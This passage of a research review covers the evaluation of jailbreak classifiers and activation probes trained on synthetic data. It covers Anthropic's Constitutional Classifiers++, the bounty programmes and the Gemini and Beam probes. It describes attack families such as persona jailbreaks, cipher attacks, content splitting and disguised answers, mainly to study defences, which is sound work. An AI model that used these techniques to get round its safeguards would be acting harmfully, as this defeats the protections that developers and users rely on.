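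| Attack | Rejected, no defence | Rejected after training on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Six methods that search for token strings | 74.1% | 96.7% |
| PAIR, in which a language model refines its own attacks | 48.9% | 93.8% |

This is the clearest success on unseen families among these experiments, because the training data contained no disguises. The models' refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded alarming rose only slightly, from 8.6% to 10.3%.

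Several things made the task easier than it sounds. Without any defence, the chatbots already rejected 71% of the attacks. Six of the nine attack types search for token strings in related ways, so the test covered fewer than nine distinct families. The requests that the attacks disguised came from the same four public collections as the training examples. With so little training data, the choice of examples could also matter a great deal. Two of the chat models rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks after training on five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks than after training on 15 plain requests.

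When Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, so that the attacks could adapt, the average rejection rate was 85.2%.

### Putting the same disguise on harmless requests

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, fine-tuned three chat models on disguised requests. They put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of disguise, including a novel in progress, academic research, and a persona with no rules. One harmless example asks a supposedly unrestricted AI how to reduce air pollution. As in Sangfor's updates, the harmless examples keep the models from learning to refuse a request just because it is disguised. The models also learn to restate the underlying request before they respond.

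The researchers developed two versions. The first adds a second round of training, with the harmless requests in their plain form, to make the model as safe as possible. The second penalises the model if its tendency to refuse varies between wrappings of the same request. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Version | Success of 15 unseen attack families | Success of GCG run against each model | Difficult harmless requests refused |
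|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 47.2% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| Two rounds of training | 9.7% | 8.9% | 52.4% |
| Consistency penalty | 12.4% | 21.8% | 28.3% |

The first version refused more than half of the difficult harmless requests, so the second is probably the better bargain for most uses.

At least five of the 15 "unseen" families tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona or mode, much like two of the training wrappers. This similarity does not explain the result, because two rounds of training cut the success rate of the other ten families from 39.5% to 9.5%, about the same final level as for the five. Similarity to the training data did not reliably predict individual results, either. One persona attack, BetterDAN, still worked 74% of the time against the Mistral model trained with the consistency penalty.

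Cipher attacks were an exception to the general improvement. Their success rate rose from 10.0% to 17.5% on the Qwen model after two rounds of training, and from 1.5% to 9.0% on Llama. Learning to restate hidden requests may have made the models better at decoding them, though Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They did test which parts of the training data mattered, using rewritten harmful requests and the Qwen model. Trained on harmful examples alone, the model refused an average of 38.7% of these requests. Adding wrapped harmless requests raised this to 43.6%. When the model restated the request but the harmless examples stayed plain, it refused 47.5%. With both changes, it refused 63.6%. The harmless examples thus affected how well the model recognised harm in a new form, as well as how often it raised false alarms.

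### What could reconcile the results

Obidov and colleagues changed the disguise between training and test but kept the same sort of request inside it. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, the disguise, the subject, the format and sometimes the meaning of "malicious" all changed. An e-mail that tells an assistant to forward some files is malicious because the wrong person wrote it, and a classifier could not learn that from requests for weapons. A classifier that does poorly on a new dataset may therefore still recognize harmful requests in a new disguise.

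The systems also had different starting points. A safety-trained chatbot already refuses most plain harmful requests, and a small adjustment can extend those refusals to disguised ones. A linear probe starts with no information about which prompts are malicious, so it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. That would explain why 15 plain requests were enough for the chatbot while tens of thousands of varied prompts were not enough for the probe. It is also consistent with the success of general models as judges, and with Anthropic's earlier results from retraining only the last layer of a large model.

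The tests also defined success differently. Obidov and colleagues counted an attack as rejected if the chatbot gave no substantial help, so a disguise that confused the chatbot counted as a success for the defence. A filter that reads only the prompt succeeds only if it detects the attack itself.

Harmless data may matter as much as any of these factors. Most of Fomin's datasets contained only one class, which encouraged probes to learn which dataset an example came from rather than whether it was harmful. None of the seven later corrections fixed this. Wu and colleagues prevented a similar shortcut by giving harmful and harmless requests the same wrappers before training.

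These explanations suggest that a classifier built on a capable language model and trained with well-matched harmless examples should catch new disguises for a subject in its training data. The classifiers did well on one such test, the 5,681 held-out attempts of January 2025. The same kind of classifier could still fail when the subject or the definition of harm changes. None of the experiments changed only the generator, so they do not show whether text from a different generator would affect a classifier as little as a new disguise or as much as a new dataset.

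## January 2026: what human attackers found, and the redesigned classifiers

The tests with held-out families mostly used attacks that researchers had already prepared, but people attacking a working filter can adapt to it. Anthropic kept paying people to attack its classifiers after the public challenge of February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what these attackers found and how the company redesigned the system.

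The first design had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Two classes of attack got past it. In one, attackers split harmful content into pieces. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read on its own.

Such attacks also tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the second attack left the model with little of its ability to answer these questions. The first did considerably less damage, and Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find a disguise that does even less.

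### Reading the answer together with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues addressed the problem mainly by changing what the classifier is given. They generated training data as in January 2025, but replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier.

An exchange classifier first reads the prompt, then checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt as the model answers. In the detective-novel example, the answer "the fourth one" reveals nothing on its own, but identifies the murderer if the prompt listed the suspects.

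Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, without special training. One reason is that many of the attacks came to resemble ciphers once the model began to answer, and the classifier had already learned to block ciphers. It had apparently learned enough from the synthetic data to catch those attacks, but the first design did not let it read the part of the exchange where they were recognisable.

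Some of the new design's improvement may come from the size of its classifiers. The new system used Claude 3.5 Haiku to read the answers instead of a smaller internal model, which made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers detect more attacks. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier tests suggested that a system's resistance to attack depends mainly on its classifiers.

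### A cheap first stage

To reduce the compute needed, the team put two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first, about a third the size of the second, checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones on. A flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can flag far more harmless traffic than a single classifier could. It passed on about 10% of exchanges.

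If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33. Running the second on a tenth of the traffic adds 0.1, so the average is 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first stage. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used less than a fifth of the compute of the original exchange classifier.

However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The team set the first stage's threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from its own earlier red-teaming would reach the second. That gives little assurance about an unfamiliar attack, because the small classifier could give it a low score even if the large one would have caught it.

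The first stage of the final system is a probe. The guarded model already produces activations as it writes, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

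The probe's score for token t is:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The estimated probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)), so a score of z_t = 0 means a 50% probability.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so training averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4. The score of 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average, −3.25, gives about 4%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

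Training also has to deal with harmful exchanges that begin innocently. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving a low score to a harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss towards the places where the probe is most suspicious:

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, p_t), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The second sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Here z̄_t is the averaged score, p_t the corresponding probability, y the label, and BCE the binary cross-entropy used in the earlier classifiers. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The table shows the loss for an invented exchange with four averaged scores, −3, −2, 0 and 3.

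| The complete exchange is | All positions weighted equally | Weighted by suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.48 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.98 | 2.91 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is small because the probe flagged it in time and its low scores at the start have little weight. If the exchange is harmless, the one confident flag makes up most of the loss. The January 2025 loss had the same purpose but came to depend on a single token. The new loss spreads the learning signal over several tokens, and probes trained with it stopped more attacks.

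### Attackers whose work was not in the training data

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included only red-teamers whose exchanges Anthropic had never used to train a classifier.

That precaution would have been unnecessary if all the training data were synthetic, which suggests that Anthropic had trained on other red-teamers' exchanges at some point. However, Cunningham and colleagues describe the data for these systems as synthetic and mention no human data. Human attacks can also enter indirectly, through synthetic attacks modelled on jailbreaks that people found. The results are therefore stronger evidence about a mainly synthetic pipeline that people kept correcting than about training on synthetic data alone.

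Separating the data by person stops the probe from benefiting from one attacker's habits of phrasing, but it does not separate attack families, because two people can use the same method.

The team set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The 1.4% figure may be slightly too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after the model had revealed something harmful.

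Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than combining the two separate classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. The probe and the classifiers had learned from much the same exchanges, so some of their misses probably came from how each one processes an exchange rather than from gaps in the data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture on the test set itself, which usually makes a result look better than it is, but a plain average of the probe and the Haiku classifier did nearly as well. They also found that training the probe on more than about a quarter of the examples did not improve it, so more examples from the same pipeline would presumably not have helped it catch the attacks it missed.

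In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

### Four systems under attack

Anthropic had people attack all four systems through its bounty programme. Participants looked for one strategy that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. The pass mark for an answer was the same as in the first bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

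| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries from attackers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

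The clearest gain is in efficiency. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The redesign cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% of real traffic, for a version of the old design that the team built for this comparison, to 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic's summary reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the final system with the 0.38% figure from January 2025. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. At 0.05%, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse 500, some of which might be real attacks.

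Four of the 13 attacks on the old design passed on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the exchange classifier also passed on all eight, after 100 hours of work. The only high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, and attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system in total.

### What 13 and 1 can show

With so few vulnerabilities, chance could explain much of the difference between the rates. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, and would find m on average in a programme of a given size, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k:

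P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

An exact 95% interval excludes values of m so low that a count at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and values so high that a count at least as low would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For one vulnerability, the limits are 0.025 and 5.57, and dividing by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. For 13 vulnerabilities, the limits are 6.92 and 22.23, which gives 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand.

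The intervals mostly overlap, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in the first system and 1 in the last, and 78% of the queries to these two systems went to the first. If the systems were equally vulnerable per query, we would expect about 11 of the 14 vulnerabilities in the first and 3 in the last, and a split at least as favourable to the last system as 13 to 1 would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The counts are compatible with the last system being anywhere from almost twice as vulnerable per query as the first to more than a hundred times less vulnerable.

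There is somewhat better evidence for the change shared by the three newer systems, which all read the answer together with its prompt. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems. If they were no better than the old design, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time.

Even this calculation implies too much certainty, because queries are not independent. One person may send thousands while developing a single idea, and two successful attacks may be versions of the same method. The bounty programme also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and stopped charging their requests against a limited credit. Free requests may have encouraged people to send more of them per idea,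 which would lower the vulnerability rate even if the system were no harder to break. The practice questions and larger rewards probably pushed the rate up.

### Who was attacking

Anthropic wrote in its summary that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. That is true only if a universal jailbreak must pass on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that passes on a majority, and the one high-risk attack on the final system passed on six or seven.

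How well the two-stage system held up depended on who attacked it. In the bounty programme, no single attack got it to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A low rate of successful attacks by bounty hunters is therefore a poor guide to what a well-equipped expert could do. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report how such experts fared against the final one.

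They advise developers to keep hiring people to attack their classifiers, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests can end up fitting its system to a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, which no choice of training data would have prevented.

### The classifiers on Anthropic's later models

By mid-2026, Anthropic was also using classifiers to stop cyberattacks. Its Claude Fable 5 model had strong cybersecurity safeguards, and SC Media reports that a public bounty of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks and no universal one. By the Poisson calculation above, finding no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.037 per thousand attempts.

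Anthropic also tested Fable 5 against an attacking language model that had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 nevertheless prompted the US government to impose export controls. The model returned at the start of July with an additional classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). As with the rapid updates described earlier, that figure measures how well the classifier blocks a technique its developer already knows. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more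 harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the two-stage design. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers by starting with a dataset of exchanges that broke its rules and altering them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic does not say whether people or models wrote the original exchanges, so these classifiers are not a clear example of synthetic-only training either.

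On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead of being refused. This limits both the harm from a successful attack and the annoyance of a false alarm. The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in the system card's attack tests ran on that fallback model. The same safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

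Anthropic has both loosened and tightened the classifiers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology. It was more cautious in cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, again has strong safeguards in both fields. Vetted organisations can apply to use the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2.

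Anthropic had found no "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 by the model's release, but it reserves that rating for methods that are easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, useful for many tasks and able to make attackers much more capable. A universal jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find would not qualify. The company does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust, and it invites security researchers to report new cyber jailbreaks.

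## 2026: experiments that change where the training data comes from

Anthropic corrected its later classifiers in response to human attacks, so their results do not show how much worse a classifier performs when it is trained only on synthetic attacks. To measure this, researchers can train the same kind of classifier on examples from different sources and compare the results on the same test. Alfano and colleagues did this in late 2026 with the cyber-misuse probe they built for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI.

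### Synthetic conversations against a mixture

The probe's full training set contained 52,387 conversations. An automated attacker supplied 17,212 of them, about a third, while 27,994 came from deployment and 7,181 from outside vendors. To compare training sources, Alfano and colleagues trained some probes on 325,469 labelled pieces of conversation from the synthetic campaign alone, and others on 316,228 from all the sources.

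They measured a partial AUC, p, which ignores thresholds that flag more than 10% of harmless pieces:

p = ½ × [1 + (A − 0.005) / 0.095]

A is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, for false positive rates from 0 to 10%. The scale is the same as for the full AUC. The average detection rate over that range is A / 0.1, which equals 1.9p − 0.9. The table gives this average for three probe designs.

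| Probe | Campaign test, campaign training | Campaign test, mixed training | Deployment and vendor test, campaign training | Deployment and vendor test, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (the main design) | 88% | 87% | 43% | 69% |
| One token at a time | 82% | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| Attention | 72% | 65% | 29% | 45% |

Mixed training raised the main probe's partial AUC on deployment and vendor conversations from 0.698 to 0.836 and lowered it by only 0.007 on new conversations from the synthetic campaign. All three designs scored highest on the campaign test when trained on the campaign alone, so a developer who tested each design only on synthetic conversations would have chosen the worse training set for real use.

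The comparison does not show that human authorship made the difference. The mixed training set included examples from the same sources as the test, so it also exposed the probes to the subjects, software and habits found in those sources. Even with the full training set, harmful conversations from deployment were harder to detect. At a strict threshold, the main probe detected 72.7% of them, compared with 92.1% of those from the campaign.

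Alfano and colleagues' probe kept getting better at detection as they added data, up to about a million labelled pieces, whereas Anthropic's probe stopped improving after about a quarter of its examples. One reason may be that Alfano and colleagues used more varied sources, although the two probes also had different designs.

Alfano and colleagues also tested the fully trained probe on single requests from CyberSecEval, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Its partial AUC was 0.867, compared with 0.877 to 0.893 for three general language models scoring the same requests. On the researchers' own main test, the probe had scored 0.884 and the language models 0.756 to 0.781. The probe may have lost its lead because it was trained on long sessions rather than single requests. Another possible reason is that one automated procedure labelled both the training data and the main test, so the probe had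 learned to reproduce that procedure's labels.

In a further test, they replayed recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, and the probe flagged 93% of those successes. But Gray Swan had also supplied some of the training data, so the source of the attacks was partly familiar, and Shade had received no feedback from the probe that it could use to adapt its attacks.

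### Six changes within one campaign

Within the synthetic campaign, Alfano and colleagues changed one condition at a time: which model produced the conversations, whether the tools were real or simulated, and whether the requests were direct or adversarial. Each training set had about 149,000 to 176,000 labelled pieces.

| Conversations in the test | Partial AUC, matching training data | Partial AUC, other training data | The other training data |
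|---|---|---|---|
| From Beam | 0.926 | 0.897 | From DeepSeek V4.1 |
| From DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.919 | 0.926 | From Beam |
| With tools that really ran | 0.903 | 0.892 | With simulated tools |
| With simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 | With tools that really ran |
| Adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 | Direct requests |
| Direct requests | 0.935 | 0.934 | Adversarial requests |

Only the first change caused a clear loss, equivalent to between five and six percentage points of average detection. The same design had lost 26 points on deployment and vendor conversations when it was trained without data from those sources.

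Even that loss may have little to do with the mismatch between training and test data. A probe trained on Beam's conversations did slightly better on DeepSeek's conversations than a probe trained on DeepSeek's own. Averaged over both directions, the mismatch lowered performance by about two points. Beam's conversations seem to have been better training material, perhaps because every probe used Beam's activations, whichever model had produced the text.

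The result is encouraging for developers who depend on a single generator, but it applies only indirectly to synthetic attacks. The change appears to have affected the model under attack, which wrote the replies and tool calls, not the model that wrote the attacks.

The small loss on adversarial requests fits Obidov and colleagues' finding that a defence trained on plain requests can resist disguised ones. Here, too, the training data and the test came from the same campaign.

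### Gemini's probes and five kinds of test

A classifier trained mainly on examples chosen by people can also fail on attacks from new sources. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The listed training set had 1,928 short attack requests that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled, 41 synthetic attacks spread over several messages, and 1,206 harmless prompts.

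The researchers made every test set differ from the training data in some way. The table gives the share of attacks missed by three probes and by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to judge the prompts. At the chosen thresholds, each system flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts.

| Attacks in the test | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Probe selected for further tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
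|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Spread over several messages | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| In existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The failures on long prompts came largely from the probes' design. An averaging probe gives every token equal weight, so a short harmful request barely affects the score of a prompt that also contains several software projects. The selected probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. It missed only 3.0% of attacks in long prompts, even though it had not trained on long prompts. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced its misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

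The last two rows come closest to testing the probe on unseen attack families, because the training data contained neither kind of disguise. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with existing jailbreaks but 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives. The subject, probe and training data were the same in both tests, so a single average for "unseen attacks" would have hidden a large weakness.

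The result on existing jailbreaks is also less reassuring than it looks. The probe missed a smaller share of them than of plain harmful requests, so the disguise itself may have raised the score. The probe might also have flagged harmless requests written in the same disguises, but none of the harmless test sets included any.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and training data from varied sources. They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

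### Four generators given the same instructions

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares generators more directly. Four language models received the same instructions and wrote training conversations for three kinds of probe: one to detect high-stakes situations, one to detect replies that could harm a person, and one to detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

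Checkervarty tested the probes on 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, most of them built from existing collections. The table gives the average AUC after training on 590 examples. The generators had received descriptions of the kinds of conversation in the tests.

| Generator | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.948 | 0.857 | 0.879 |
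| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.896 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.710 |

The best generator depended on the task and the number of examples. Llama produced the best data for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. The choice of generator changed the AUC by 0.05 for harmful replies and 0.22 for following instructions. With 80 examples, Llama's data was better than DeepSeek's for following instructions, but with 590 it was worse.

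In Checkervarty's analysis of how quickly the probes learned, however, the generator accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation, while the concept and test set accounted for 42% to 45%. The generator also had almost no effect on the score that a probe would eventually reach.

That last finding calls for caution because the eventual score comes from a curve fitted to the results, and some probes were still improving at 590 examples. The analysis also left out probes that barely improved with more data, most of which were for following instructions. For a developer with a limited set of examples, the differences in the table matter more than an estimate of the score with unlimited data.

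Combining the generators' data helped with only one of the concepts, high-stakes situations. A probe trained on 50 examples from each of the four generators, produced with general instructions that did not describe the tests, reached an AUC of 0.939. With the same instructions, no single generator's data gave more than 0.900, even with 590 examples, so the gain cannot be due only to the combined set having more examples. Combining the data made little difference for harmful replies, and for following instructions it did worse than Llama's data alone on four of the six test sets.

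### When synthetic tests flatter the probe

Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. For harmful replies, the kinds included an AI system making a decision in an institution and advice about a personal dilemma. These kinds differ from attack families because nobody is trying to disguise anything, but the test similarly measures whether a probe can recognise a concept in an unfamiliar form. The table gives the median AUC on the kinds not used in training.

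| Concept | Synthetic training, synthetic test | Synthetic training, evaluation test | Existing-data training, evaluation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

When the test conversations also came from the generator, the scores were 0.13 to 0.18 higher than on the evaluation sets. Holding out a kind of conversation therefore did not make the synthetic test realistic. A developer could hold out whole attack families, get a good result, and still overestimate how well the classifier would do on attacks from other sources.

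The last two columns are more favourable to synthetic training. For two of the three concepts, probes trained on synthetic conversations and probes trained on existing data did about equally well on unfamiliar kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Much of the difficulty apparently lay in recognising a new kind of conversation, whatever the source of the training examples.

On familiar kinds, probes trained on examples from the existing collections scored close to perfect on the matching tests for all three concepts. Probes trained on synthetic examples of the same kinds reached median eventual scores of 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more such examples did not close the gap. Instructions that a language model wrote after reading the test conversations sometimes helped greatly, but writing them requires examples that a developer facing a new threat may not have.

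The synthetic probes also had some help of this sort, because Checkervarty used a separate set of labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests to decide when to stop training. A developer with no real examples could not do that, so the experiment is slightly easier than training on synthetic data alone.

The number of examples mattered less than which kinds they covered. Typically, 7 to 17 examples of the right kind were enough for half of a probe's improvement on that kind. A synthetic training set without the tested kind still achieved 90% of the complete set's improvement for harmful replies and 67% for following instructions. Generating thousands of similar attacks may therefore add little if an important kind is missing, but how much a missing kind matters depends on the concept.

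Kirch and other colleagues reached a related conclusion in a 2026 paper on ways to generate training data for probes. According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour", and that it mattered most for behaviours that depend on the intent of a response rather than on its surface form. Harmful requests may often belong in that group, since someone repairing a software flaw and someone exploiting it can ask the same question.

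### Human prompts in a combined score

Developers can also test a classifier trained on synthetic attacks on attacks that people have written. In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested less expensive classifiers on a set of about 4,000 generated attacks and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other classifiers.

They report only a combined score, which could hide a large loss on the human prompts. Suppose a classifier caught 95% of the generated attacks and 75% of the human ones. Its overall detection rate would be 87%, and a reader could not tell that it missed human attacks five times as often as generated ones.

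The selection of human prompts may also have made the test easier. Cunningham and colleagues included a prompt only if Anthropic's output classifier had flagged the resulting answer as harmful. The test therefore left out any attack whose answer was disguised well enough to evade that classifier. Because the classifier was trained on synthetic data, it may have missed some of the attacks least like the synthetic ones.

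The people who wrote the prompts had no access to the new classifiers, so they could not tailor their prompts to evade them. The test therefore supports the claim that training on synthetic attacks can help classifiers detect some attacks written by people, but it cannot show how much detection falls when people, rather than the generator, write the attacks.

### A comparison with detectors of AI-written text

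Research on detecting AI-written text offers another comparison, although such a detector is meant to find the generator's style, whereas a harmful-content classifier should ignore it. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from people's, then tested them on answers from five other models.

A detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.976 to 0.993 on the other models' answers to questions from the same collection. On a second collection of questions, its AUC fell to 0.858 for one model's answers. A detector based on DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607 on the second collection, whichever model had written the answers. Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of subject domain is a greater obstacle than a change of model.

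The two collections overlap in subject, which weakens that conclusion. About 69% of the questions in the first came from the Reddit forum that supplied the second, so differences in formatting or in the human answers may have mattered more than the topics. The loss also depended on the detector. One based on BERT did about equally well on both collections for two of the three models with reported results for both.

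Simpler classifiers, which worked from numerical summaries of each text, were more sensitive to which model had written the answers. The best type had AUCs of 0.976 and 0.992 in two tests where the same model had written the training and test answers. Its AUC was between 0.818 and 0.941 when a different model had written the test answers.

These results suggest a problem with testing a harmful-content classifier on attacks from a second generator. Two language models may write differently from each other but even more differently from a person. If a classifier has partly learned to treat AI-written prose as harmful, it may also do well on the second model's attacks. The test would then suggest that the classifier has not learned its generator's style, when it has partly learned a style that both generators share.

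Paraphrasing the training data with a language model may not remove the generator's style. When Baidya and colleagues had a small model lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers to sound more human, the answers became easier to detect as machine-written in nine of ten comparisons. Heavier rewriting usually made them harder to detect. Including harmless examples from the same generator, as in some of the earlier experiments, is a better safeguard.

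### Separating the generator from the attack family

None of these experiments isolates both the generator and the attack family. To do so, an experiment would vary each separately and then both together, while keeping the subject of the harmful requests fixed.

In the detective-novel example, the publisher could train a classifier on proofreader stories from generator A and then test it on four sets of attacks. Two sets would contain new proofreader stories, one from A and one from generator B. The other two would contain requests for the murderer's name one letter at a time, again one from A and one from B. The table gives invented detection rates, all at the same false positive rate.

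| Invented detection rates | Attacks from A | Attacks from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader stories (familiar family) | 98% | 95% | 96.5% |
| One letter at a time (unseen family) | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Average | 84% | 75% | 79.5% |

The average effect of changing the generator is 84 − 75 = 9 percentage points, and that of changing the family is 96.5 − 62.5 = 34 points. But the drop from changing the generator is only 3 points for the familiar family and 15 for the unseen one, so the interaction is 15 − 3 = 12 points.

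Changing the generator alone lowers the detection rate from 98% by 3 points, and changing the family alone lowers it by 28. Adding the two losses would predict a rate of 67% when both change, but the classifier detects 55%. Because of this interaction, the publisher could not predict the worst result by testing each change separately. Real attackers usually differ from the training data in both respects, so the 55% figure is more relevant.

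The test would need many attacks to measure this reliably. If the attacks in each set were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be:

√{[0.98(0.02) + 0.95(0.05) + 0.70(0.30) + 0.55(0.45)] / n}

Here n is the number of attacks in each of the four sets. With 100 attacks per set, the standard error is 7.2 points, so an interaction of 12 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per set, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, but the result would still apply to only one unseen family. The publisher would need to repeat the experiment with several families, because results for jailbreaks and narratives differed in the Gemini tests.

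The publisher should also train a second classifier on B's attacks, keeping everything else about the training and the thresholds the same, and run the same four tests. Without this reverse test, it could not tell whether the first classifier had overfitted to A's style or B's attacks were harder to detect. Alfano and colleagues' comparison of Beam and DeepSeek shows how a reverse test can change the interpretation of the results.

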